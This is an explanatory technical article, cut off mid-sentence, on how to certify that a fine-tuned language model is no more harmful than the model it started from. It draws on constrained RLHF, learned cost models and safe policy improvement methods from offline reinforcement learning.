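# Fine-tuning a language model without making it more harmful than the model it started from

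## Reference models, cost models and three kinds of promise about harm

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a comparatively small set of examples, so that it does one job better or answers in a particular style. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, and the new model keeps most of the old one's behaviour. But it may not keep refusing harmful requests, so a developer may want to promise that the tuned model does no more harm than the model it came from. In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from recorded data alone, researchers can make this kind of promise and state the probability that it fails. Whether anyone can do the same for a language model depends on exactly what is promised, and stating that requires a few definitions.

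A language model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole response. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats such a model as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy π maps each prompt x to a distribution π(·|x) over all possible responses y. The same model can refuse a dangerous request nine times and comply the tenth, so its harmfulness depends on how often it gives harmful responses and can't be judged from a single conversation.

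Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, until the model produces outputs like those in the examples. This takes little data. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, sets a minimum of ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. But the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one subject can change the distribution of responses on a very different one.

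Fin, Intercom's customer-service agent, is an everyday example of fine-tuning. It resolves almost two million customer issues a week, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, and by March 2026 nearly all of its English chat and email ran on Intercom's own model, Apex. VentureBeat reported that Intercom had made Apex by further training an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on customer-service data gathered through Fin. Intercom declined to name the original model. Doyle (2025) writes in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that Fin's models are trained on logs of Fin's own conversations, with identifying details removed. These logs presumably contain many conversations about refunds and lost passwords but very few examples of when to refuse. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for measuring how fine-tuning affects safety, describes a similar arrangement at companies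 that tune models for their customers. The provider trains a chat model once, at great expense, to refuse harmful requests, then tunes it lightly on each customer's data and implicitly assumes that it will still refuse. That assumption may be wrong, because tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes from earlier experiments.

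The reference model, π_ref, is the model that fine-tuning starts from. The candidate model, π, is the tuned model under consideration for release. In Intercom's case, the reference model would be the unnamed open-weight model and the candidate would be Apex just before it went live.

### Two scores learned from comparisons

Comparing how harmful the two models are requires a score for the harm in each response. Nobody can write down a formula for that score, so developers learn a scoring function from preference data, in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. Much early work asked only which response was better, so raters had to weigh usefulness against danger in a single judgement. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. In its example, a user asks for instructions to synthesise methamphetamine, and a complete and accurate recipe ranks high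 for helpfulness but is also extremely harmful.

More than 70 crowdworkers built the BeaverTails dataset. They first labeled question-and-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant free of risk in all 14 listed categories of harm. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release holds 333,963 safety labels on 99,734 distinct pairs, plus 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and as many for harmlessness. The workers agreed on about 82% of the safety labels but on only 62% of the helpfulness comparisons and 61% of the harmlessness comparisons. Those last two rates are not far above the 50% expected by chance, so any score learned from the comparisons will also be noisy.

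The step from comparisons to scores usually goes through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₀ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and a 2-point lead raises that to about 88%. Training adjusts the scoring function, a neural network, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained two such networks independently. The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons and scores how helpful a response is. The cost model, c(x, y), learns from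 the harmlessness comparisons, with the more harmful response counted as the winner, so a higher cost means more harm.

The formula uses only the differences between costs. Adding 5 to the cost of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same, so comparisons alone cannot establish which cost separates safe responses from unsafe ones. Dai and colleagues therefore also used the safety labels. They imagined a response exactly on the boundary, gave it a cost of zero, and trained the cost model to put unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that zero can still fail to separate the two. A prompt with k responses supplies k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, and they constructed a case with five responses in which the comparisons outweigh the labels and push the cost of a safe response above zero.

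That dispute matters a good deal for a rule such as "average cost must be below zero", but less for a rule that compares two models on the same prompts. As Huang and colleagues point out, a shift that affects all responses to a prompt equally cancels when one model's cost is subtracted from the other's.

### From a penalty to a constraint

With a reward model in hand, the usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF: the developer trains the policy to produce responses that score well. Pushing the reward up without restraint tends to degrade the responses, since the reward model is only an approximation of what people want. The standard objective therefore charges for distance from the reference model:

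maximise E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E_π is the average over prompts from some distribution and over the policy's responses to them. The KL divergence is the same average taken of the natural logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), and its units are called nats. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. β sets the penalty per nat.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the relation between reward and the best policy for this objective. Rearranged, it is

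π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimum takes the reference model's distribution and tilts it towards reward. Suppose that β is 0.5 and that the reference model gives a certain reply 1% of the time, a reply which the reward model scores one point above every alternative. The tilt multiplies its odds by e², about 7.4, and its share rises to about 7%. If the reply is the drug recipe, harm on that prompt has gone up sevenfold, at a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Cost appears nowhere in the objective, so nothing in it objects.

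Constrained versions put cost in. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, write the common form as the objective above with one condition attached,

subject to E_π[c(x, y)] ≤ τ,

for a threshold τ that the developer chooses. Dai and colleagues had begun from a stricter condition, that every response to every prompt have a cost of at most zero. They gave it up because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee something about all possible responses, and settled for the average. The concession is a real one. If cost falls by 0.1 on 99 prompts and rises by 5 on the hundredth, the average has improved, and one user in a hundred is much worse off.

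A promise about fine-tuning needs a threshold that refers to the model the developer started with. The constraint is

E_π[c(x, y)] ≤ E_ref[c(x, y)] + m,

where E_ref averages over the same prompts but over the reference model's responses, and m is the margin, the increase in harm that the developer still tolerates. A negative margin demands an improvement. Huang and colleagues state their training problem in this form, though with safety scores in place of costs, so that their signs run the other way. They also note that it is mathematically equivalent to the fixed threshold: set τ to the reference model's expected cost plus m. For anyone who has to check the constraint, there is still a practical difference. A fixed τ is a known number, whereas the reference model's expected cost is itself something to estimate from samples.

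The constraint is also relative in another sense, because a candidate can satisfy it and still be quite harmful if the reference model was. Even a small margin can allow many more harmful conversations at scale. For an agent handling almost two million issues a week, an increase of half a percentage point in conversations with a harmful reply would add nearly 10,000 such conversations a week.

### What a guarantee can mean

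Papers on constrained fine-tuning speak of guarantees, and of methods that are provable or certifiable, for statements of three quite different kinds.

Many of these statements concern the ideal solution of the training problem. Huang and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Then, for some weight λ on cost (the Lagrange multiplier), maximising reward minus λ times cost, with the KL penalty still in place, also solves the constrained problem, so the resulting policy meets the constraint. The theorem is sound, but it assumes a policy that can assign any probability to any response. A neural network with a fixed set of weights cannot do this, and training stops short of the optimum anyway. *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) notes that methods which alternate between updating the model and updating λ often fail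 to converge, while methods that compute λ once do not reach the best solution available to an actual network. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the standard convergence results for the alternating methods apply to an average over all the models that training passes through, whereas a developer releases the last one.

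The title of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* can easily mislead readers into expecting a guarantee about the trained model. Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess of expected cost over the threshold. They state a theorem that the optimal policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward. In their experiments, they use a moderate fixed weight without using R_max. Even with the prescribed weight, the theorem would apply to the optimum of the penalised problem, not to the model that training produced. Such results are a good reason to expect a decent candidate, but they don't show whether a particular candidate violates the constraint.

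A computed bound does apply to the particular candidate. Suppose a harmful response has a cost of 1 and any other a cost of 0, and the importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of a response divided by the reference model's, never exceeds 2. If the reference model responds harmfully 1% of the time, the candidate does so at most 2% of the time, however it was produced. But the weight can easily exceed 2 because it is a product over the response's tokens. If each of 300 tokens becomes just 1% more likely, the weight is already about 20. Other bounds use the KL divergence, which is an average and so less sensitive to single responses. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the exact trade-off between KL divergence and the highest reward any policy can reach. The same mathematics, with cost in place of reward, gives the highest expected cost a candidate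 at a given divergence could have. Such a bound can be correct but still too high to base a release on.

The remaining kind of promise is about a procedure, and it comes with a failure probability δ: the procedure releases a model that violates the constraint with probability at most δ. Only this is a certificate, and it needs a test on data to back it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, built a fine-tuning method called HC-RLHF around such a promise, which they write as

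Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the data, alg is the entire procedure from data to released model, and g is the amount by which the model's expected cost exceeds the threshold. HC-RLHF splits the data in two, trains a candidate on one part, and uses the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's cost. If the bound is within the threshold, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to the base model. HC-RLHF's threshold is a fixed number. For the constraint relative to the reference model, g would be E_π[c] − E_ref[c] − m.

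The probability in this formula is over the draw of the data and any randomness in training. Setting δ = 0.05 therefore does not mean that 95% of released models are safe. Suppose a hundred teams run the procedure on fresh data, and every team trains a candidate that violates the constraint. On average, at most five of those candidates are released, but every released model violates the constraint. A certificate also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful, since a procedure that rejects every candidate satisfies the formula with δ = 0.

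Rejection also has a definite meaning when the comparison is with the reference model. The developer keeps the reference model, so the cost difference is zero and the constraint holds for any margin of zero or more. A negative margin requires an improvement over the reference model, so although the developer has released nothing that violates the constraint, the model still in service does not meet it.

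## The guarantee in offline reinforcement learning and what changes for language models

The formula Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ comes from offline reinforcement learning, where trying out a bad policy can do damage. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) point out in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* that a new rule for treating patients or managing crops may take years to show its faults. The rule may stay in use all that time.

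In offline reinforcement learning, a policy maps the current state to an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. A trajectory is a record of a sequence of these steps. The policy that produced the trajectories is the baseline, which corresponds to the reference model in fine-tuning. The aim is to find, from the trajectories alone, a policy that does at least as well as the baseline.

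The obvious method is to estimate each action's outcome from the records and then pick the best policy under those estimates. Laroche and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves. The baseline made some moves so rarely that even large datasets held only one or two examples, and a couple of lucky outcomes could make a poor move look excellent. The resulting policies beat the baseline on average but were catastrophic fairly often.

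### Choosing on one part of the data, testing on the other

A developer could check the new policy against the records before using it, but the check is unreliable if the developer used the same records to choose the policy. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, give an example with two policies. Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability δ. If the developer tests two policies and releases one if either passes, the chance of releasing a bad policy can be as high as 2δ. If the developer searches through thousands of policies, some will pass by luck.

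The remedy is to hold back most of the data for testing. The procedure uses one fifth of the trajectories to search, by any method, for a single candidate policy. It uses the other four fifths to test that candidate once. The test estimates the candidate's performance, giving more weight to trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the baseline did, and computes a lower confidence bound. If the bound reaches the performance that the user demanded, the procedure returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

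How much data this takes depends on the bound. A concentration inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, needed 900 trajectories to improve the policy in Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A bootstrap bound, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies, could work with as few as 50, but its error rate can exceed δ. In practice the bounds were conservative. At an allowed error rate of 5%, the procedure wrongly passed a policy in under 0.6% of Mountain Car trials and in none of the trials on a small grid or on real advertising data.

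These experiments set the demanded performance to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. If that estimate happened to be too low, a policy worse than the initial one could pass without any error in the test. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, put the comparison into the constraint itself. Their Seldonian framework, which takes its name from a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, lets the user define one or more measures g of undesirable behavior, each with its own δ, and makes the algorithm's designer responsible for meeting them. For reinforcement learning they used

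g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ],

where θ₀ is the initial policy, θ the new one and H the history of what happened. If r′ is −1 whenever something undesirable occurs and 0 otherwise, g is the increase in the probability of that event. Requiring g ≤ 0 is then the relative constraint on harm with a margin of zero.

The Seldonian algorithm was tested on insulin dosing for a person with type 1 diabetes, in a metabolic simulator. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with three to six months of data. A penalty doesn't rule out harm, because enough reward elsewhere, or an error in the estimates, can outweigh it.

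### Departing from the baseline only where the data are plentiful

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), introduced by Laroche and colleagues, limits how far the search can depart from the baseline policy where data are scarce. The method counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the data. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. Suppose that in some state the baseline chooses action A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that only C falls below the threshold, with three examples in the data. The new policy keeps C at 20% and gives the remaining 80% to whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value.

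Because the new policy differs from the baseline only where the estimates are good, its true performance can be bounded. With probability at least 1 − δ it falls short of the baseline by no more than

(4·V_max / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ)),

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max bounds the value of any policy, and γ is the discount factor, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay. (The full theorem also credits the new policy with its estimated gain.)

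In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated how much data this bound requires. In their test problem, a boat on a river has 25 possible positions and five ways to paddle, and the baseline policy scores about 30. To guarantee a loss of at most 8 points with δ = 0.05, SPIBB needs about 1.8 million visits to a state-action pair before it may change the policy there. When they ignored the guarantee and chose the visit threshold N that gave the best results, they settled on 7. Later papers, including *More for Less* (2023) and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025), have tightened the bounds. But in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) still call the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee prohibitive.

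A fixed threshold is also crude, since it allows no change to a pair with N − 1 visits and any change to a pair with N + 1. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced it with a limit, ε, on a weighted sum of the changes in each state. The size of each change in an action's probability is multiplied by an error bound e(x, a), which shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. If e is 0.5 for two actions, moving 10 percentage points of probability from one to the other adds 0.1 to the sum. With a hundred times as much data, the same move adds 0.01.

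### Several objectives at once

SPIBB protects a single score, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model may want to protect helpfulness and several kinds of harmlessness separately. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extended the method to d reward functions. They require

P(J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ for every k | D) > 1 − δ,

where J_k(π) is the policy's expected total reward of kind k, π_b is the baseline and ζ is the loss that the user tolerates. The words "for every k" stand inside the probability, so δ covers all the objectives together. As they write it, the probability is Bayesian: it ranges over the environments that remain plausible given the data D, not over repeated draws of the data.

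The user also supplies weights that combine the d rewards into one quantity to maximise. Constraining only the weighted sum would not do, because a large gain on one objective could pay for a loss on another. The method therefore solves a small optimisation problem in each state x under two kinds of condition:

Σₐ e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ ε,

Σₐ π(a|x) · Adv_k(x, a) ≥ 0 for every k.

The upper line is Nadjahi and colleagues' limit on policy change, and the lower line gives the advantage constraints. Adv_k(x, a) is the estimated amount by which action a beats the baseline's average choice in state x, measured on objective k. The new policy must therefore look at least as good as the baseline on each objective in every state.

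Proposition 3.1 of the paper turns these conditions into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every objective k and from any starting state x,

v_k(π, x) − v_k(π_b, x) ≥ −ε · v_max / (1 − γ),

where v_k is the expected discounted reward of kind k. The right-hand side is the slack, and it is easy to overlook how large it can be. In the river problem Scholl and colleagues use a maximum of 40 and γ = 0.95, so ε = 0.01 gives a slack of 0.01 · 40 / 0.05 = 8 points. Cutting that to one point means cutting ε to 0.00125, which leaves very little room to change the policy. "No worse than the baseline" really means "not worse by more than the slack".

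The proof also has a gap. Proposition 3.1 uses a theorem from Nadjahi and colleagues that applies Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for averages of independent quantities, to values computed from a fitted model of the environment. Scholl and colleagues could find no justification for that step and proved a corrected version in which the values are plain averages of independent recorded returns. They also showed that an assumption behind the variant without advantage constraints does not hold in general, so the constraints that Satija and colleagues added are worth having.

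Adding objectives slightly widens the error bound on the rewards, which depends on the number of objectives, d, only through √ln(2·|X|·|A|·d/δ). With 750 states, 25 actions and δ = 0.05, going from one objective to 14, the number of harm categories in the BeaverTails data, widens the bound by about 9%. But more objectives make it harder to find a policy that satisfies all the constraints. In grid-world experiments with more than 17 objectives, Satija and colleagues found that their methods became very conservative and that keeping the baseline was usually the best choice.

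In tests with two objectives on 100 random grids, with δ = 0.1, the method kept its failure rate below the promised 10% when ε was small, even with only ten trajectories. Maximising the weighted sum alone failed often at every dataset size. A second test used the records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis and scored policies on survival and on their use of rare treatments, where lower is better. When the user's weights counted survival alone, plain optimisation raised the estimated survival score from 65 to 98 but doubled the rare-treatment score from 14 to 28. The constrained policy reached only 66 on survival and kept the rare-treatment score at 13. The guarantee appears to sacrifice most of the survival gain, although the 98 is an estimate and may be unreliable, because that policy relies on treatments with few examples in the data.

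Satija and colleagues also built a split-and-test version, which tests each objective at δ/d. After training a policy, it forms ten mixtures of that policy with the baseline, tests them all on the same held-out data and returns the best one that passes. Testing several candidates on the same data is a flaw that Thomas and colleagues had warned about in 2015. With δ = 0.1, ten tests could in the worst case leave no guarantee. The mixtures resemble one another, so the true error rate is probably far lower, and the observed failure rate stayed below 10%.

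### What carries over to language models

Text generation fits the same scheme if the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) uses this description to apply ideas from offline reinforcement learning to language-model training. One of these ideas is pessimism, which means assigning lower value to whatever the data cover poorly.

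Counting visits does not work for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible openings of ten tokens, and almost every full response is new. No count would reach the threshold, so SPIBB would copy the reference model everywhere, which is safe but improves nothing. The bound also contains 2^|X| inside a logarithm, so the number of visits it requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of states. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees of this kind largely concern offline problems small enough to list in a table.

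One way around this is to count similar cases as partial visits. Laroche and colleagues did this successfully for a simulated helicopter, measuring similarity by the distance between positions and velocities. This works because helicopters with nearly the same position and velocity behave in nearly the same way. But replies that differ by a single character can have very different effects, such as recommending 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5. A KL penalty also keeps the model near the reference model, but it penalizes a given change equally whether there is a lot of data behind it or very little.

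The split-and-test logic does carry over to language models, because it doesn't depend on the number of states. It needs independent measurements whose average is the quantity in the constraint, however complicated the policy is. HC-RLHF applies this logic with prompts as the data.

Some of the work is easier with language models. In dialogue systems, drug trials and crop management, people often supervise data collection and nobody knows the baseline's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates them from the records. A developer who holds the reference model's weights can compute the exact probability of any response, and therefore exact importance weights.

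The developer can also sample the candidate without deploying it. Testing an insulin policy takes a patient or a good simulator, but a candidate language model can answer 10,000 stored prompts overnight with no user reading the replies. The developer then doesn't need to infer the candidate's performance from another policy's behavior. The reference model can answer the same prompts, so the test can estimate how harmful both models are together instead of relying on a fixed guess at the baseline's performance.

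All this is possible because the dynamics of a single exchange are known. After each token, the new state is the old text with that token added. Much of SPIBB deals with errors in estimating where an action leads, which don't arise here. Chittepu and colleagues note that RLHF traditionally treats the whole response as one step.

Developers still don't know which prompts will arrive or how harmful the responses are, and extra computing power helps little with either. Thomas and colleagues assumed in 2015 that the process generating their data would not change, and warned that their guarantees are only approximate when it does. But users of a language model change what they ask, partly in reaction to the model. Dangerous requests may also be too rare to show up in a sample. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 10,000 prompts will contain none about 37% of the time.

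Reliable harm labels are also scarce, because whether a reply is harmful is a judgement, and the BeaverTails workers often disagreed about it. In a grid world, by contrast, the record shows whether the agent stepped into a pit. A learned cost model can easily score a million replies, but if it consistently underrates some kind of harm, scoring more replies makes the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

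### Conversations and tools

Much of the advantage is lost when a conversation has several turns. In a recorded conversation, the user's second message responds to the reference model's first reply. If the candidate asks a question where the reference model refused, the stored message no longer responds to what the model said, and nobody knows what the user would have written instead. The next state again depends on something outside the model, in this case the user, as it does when a patient is given an injection.

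The developer can use simulated users, but the result then depends on the simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists improving a policy safely after offline training among the open mathematical questions, and notes that a policy may be safe in the simulator and unsafe in reality. Reweighting recorded conversations avoids the simulator, but Laroche and colleagues cite a result that the data such methods need grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each turn multiplied the requirement by 1.5, a ten-turn conversation would need about 58 times as many records as a test without reweighting. The remaining option is a live trial on a small share of users, which exposes people to an untested policy, the risk that offline methods were meant to avoid.

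Tools add a further difficulty because sampling from a model that uses them can have real consequences. An agent that sends emails or issues refunds can't safely be run 10,000 times against the real systems. The developer has to build copies of those systems for testing, and the results will apply to the real systems only as far as the copies respond like the originals.

### When the fallback is itself too harmful

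In the multi-objective method, the baseline always satisfies the constraints because keeping the policy unchanged uses none of the budget ε, and the baseline's average advantage over itself is zero on every objective. The optimisation problem therefore always has a solution. The reference model also trivially meets a relative constraint, unless the margin is negative.

Under an absolute constraint, returning to the reference model may not be safe. Suppose at most 1% of replies may be harmful, and the reference model's rate is 3% while the candidate's is 2%. The test should reject the candidate, and if the developer then returns to the reference model, users get the more harmful of the two. The formal guarantee still holds, because Seldonian algorithms count "No Solution Found" as safe by convention. That convention is reasonable if rejection means that no model is deployed, but not if the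 developer returns to a base model that exceeds the limit, as HC-RLHF permits.

Satija and colleagues describe how their method could handle an absolute threshold. It would certify that a new policy meets the threshold only if the baseline's value plus the estimated improvement, minus the error terms, reaches it. Otherwise it would return no solution. Galesloot and colleagues make the same criticism of SPIBB in general, that it assumes the baseline is safe and puts no lower bound on the new policy's safety. They add a shield, which blocks any action whose worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state is too high. The shield prevented unsafe policies in most of their experiments, but it requires knowing in advance which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. For a language model, that would mean knowing which texts are harmful before the test begins.

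## Stating the constraint: which reference, which measure of harm, which margin

The constraint E_π[c(x, y)] ≤ E_ref[c(x, y)] + m leaves the developer to choose the reference model, the measure of harm and the margin. Because of these choices, two developers can both truthfully say that their new model is no more harmful than its reference model and mean very different things.

### The reference model

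Requiring a fine-tuned model to be no more harmful than a reference model guarantees little if the reference is itself harmful. Dai and colleagues tested Alpaca-7B, an early chat model trained only to follow instructions, on prompts meant to test for harm, and crowdworkers judged 53.08% of its responses harmful. Three rounds of safety training reduced the rate to 2.45%. A candidate with a rate of 20% would satisfy the constraint if the reference were the original Alpaca-7B, but it would give harmful responses about eight times as often as the safety-trained version.

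Experiments on constrained fine-tuning often start from a model that, like the original Alpaca-7B, gives many unsafe responses. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, to follow instructions and used the result as their reference model. Their cost model classified about 55% of its responses as safe. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) started from Alpaca-7B and a tuned Llama3.2-3B. Their cost model classified 44% of Alpaca-7B's responses and 42% of the tuned Llama3.2-3B's as safe.

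Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gives both harmless and harmful responses, which makes any improvement easier to see. But if a company tunes a safety-trained chat model that gives only 2% harmful responses, tuning can make the model much worse but only slightly safer. A method that improves a model with 55% safe responses might not keep one with 98% safe responses from getting worse.

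Peng and colleagues, like Dai and colleagues, hold the average or individual costs to a fixed threshold and use the reference model only to anchor the KL penalty. In RAD, the method Chittepu and colleagues tested, the reference model is also the standard for harm. The mathematics allows a different model for each purpose. A developer who starts from a raw model could compare the candidate with the safety-trained chat version of that model, if one exists. The starting model would then not automatically meet the constraint, so the developer would have to fall back on the chat version if the candidate failed.

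### Absolute thresholds and the missing zero

A developer could also drop the reference model from the constraint and require the average cost to stay below a fixed number, usually zero. Whether that makes sense depends on how the cost model learned its scale.

Take a cost model c(x, y) and any function f(x) that depends only on the prompt, and define a second cost model c′(x, y) = c(x, y) + f(x). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater finds y₁ more harmful than y₀ is then

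σ(c′(x, y₁) − c′(x, y₀)) = σ(c(x, y₁) + f(x) − c(x, y₀) − f(x)) = σ(c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₀)).

The two cost models predict every comparison equally well, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. *From Approximation to Emergence: A Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same point about reward models. Training them is logistic regression on score differences, so the resulting scores are not absolute measurements.

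The shift has different effects on the two kinds of constraint. Averaging over prompts and responses gives

E_π[c′] = E_π[c] + E[f(x)],

E_π[c′] − E_ref[c′] = E_π[c] − E_ref[c].

The shift drops out of the second line because both models answer the same prompts and f(x) is the same whatever they answer. If the candidate's average cost is −1 and the reference model's is 0.5, the candidate meets a threshold of zero. Adding 3 to the cost of every response on half of the prompts raises the averages to 0.5 and 2. The candidate then fails, although the difference between the models is still −1.5. Huang and colleagues give this invariance as one reason for stating their constraint with a margin. The invariance also holds in their analysis of errors in the learned safety scores. They measure the error on differences between two responses to the same prompt, so a shift of any size counts as no error,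 and they prove that the ideal policy then misses the margin by an amount of the same order as the error.

The size of such shifts in real models has to be measured. *Poolwise* (2026) compares how much reward-model scores vary between and within prompts with how much human ratings do. It also cites a method that learns an offset for each prompt template and subtracts it before training the policy, which suggests that the offsets are not always negligible.

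Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, fixes the zero with safety labels. If y_w is the more harmful of two responses and y_l the less harmful one, the cost model minimises the average of

−log σ(c(x, y_w) − c(x, y_l)) − log σ(s_w · c(x, y_w)) − log σ(s_l · c(x, y_l)),

where s is +1 for a response that the crowdworkers labeled harmful and −1 for one they labeled harmless. A shift leaves the first term alone but changes the other two. A harmful response with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the loss through its label. Lower all the costs on that prompt by 3, and the response has a cost of −1 and adds 1.31. The fit isn't perfect: the sign of the cost agreed with the label for 95.62% of test responses in the first round of Safe RLHF, but for only about 85% in the second and third.

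Chittepu and colleagues described the two label terms as a way to artificially inflate the costs of harmful responses and deflate those of harmless ones. They left the terms out of HC-RLHF and trained the cost model on comparisons alone, but kept a threshold of τ = 0 in their main experiments. They counted a response as harmful when its cost was above that threshold, and reported that 97% to 99% of responses were safe.

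Together, these papers suggest that passing HC-RLHF's test at τ = 0 need not mean that the average response is on the safe side of any meaningful threshold, though this is an inference that none of them states. Given the test's assumptions, the certificate is valid for the cost model that was trained, but another cost model could fit the same comparisons equally well and reverse the verdict. The papers also suggest that a certificate for the difference in cost from the reference model would not have this weakness.

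The same doubt applies to the 55% in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. That paper's stated training objective also contains only comparisons, and the reference model's average cost was about zero. If zero simply fell near the middle of the reference model's scores, we would expect a share near one half. The 55% may still be roughly right, since the crowdworkers found about half of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, but the comparisons alone can't establish whether it is.

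Other papers treat zero similarly. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) learns costs from comparisons and starts from the requirement that every response cost less than zero. *BSO* (2026) defines a response as unsafe when its cost is positive, which works as long as something other than comparisons has fixed the zero. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a way to fix a reward model's zero within the choice data. Raters may also reject what they are offered, and a response's score is the log-odds of choosing it over that outside option, so a positive score means the response is acceptable.

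Even when zero is well defined, an absolute threshold is stricter for some starting models than for others. Peng and colleagues used a cost model from Safe RLHF, trained on safety labels, that gave Alpaca-7B an average cost of 6.24, so a threshold of zero required a large improvement. Their training brought the average down to −13.85. If a developer then tuned that safer model under the same threshold, the average could rise by 13.85, erasing more than two thirds of the improvement without violating the constraint.

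A relative constraint still depends on what a cost difference measures. In the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 3 means that raters would call one response more harmful about 95% of the time. This measures how reliably raters agree, not how severe the harm is. Nearly everyone may agree that a mild insult is worse than a polite reply and that a working bomb recipe is worse than a refusal. Both differences could be about 3, so an average would count them equally, even after subtracting the reference model's cost.

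### The average and the worst responses

In any average, low costs on some prompts can offset harm on others, a weakness that Peng and colleagues call safety compensation. In their example, a model's two responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds even though the second response is unsafe.

Peng and colleagues replaced the cost in the penalty with max(c, 0), so that a safe response counts as zero however safe it is and can't offset a harmful response with a cost of 5. With Alpaca-7B, their cost model rated 96% of the resulting model's responses safe, against 91% for Safe RLHF. With Llama3.2-3B the figures were 91% and 77%. Pandit and colleagues prefer to constrain the average cost because a separate constraint on every response makes training focus on the worst violation and become brittle. That objection is weaker here because Peng and colleagues penalise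 the average of the positive costs, not the single highest one. But their penalty treats costs above and below zero differently, so it depends heavily on zero correctly separating safe responses from unsafe ones.

Chittepu and colleagues wanted to control the whole distribution of costs and to compare it with the reference model's. RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance, does this with quantiles. Write Q_π(q) for the cost that a share q of the candidate's responses do not exceed, so that Q_π(0.9) = 4 means that 90% of them cost at most 4. Q_ref(q) is the same for the reference model. The candidate's costs are smaller in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance if

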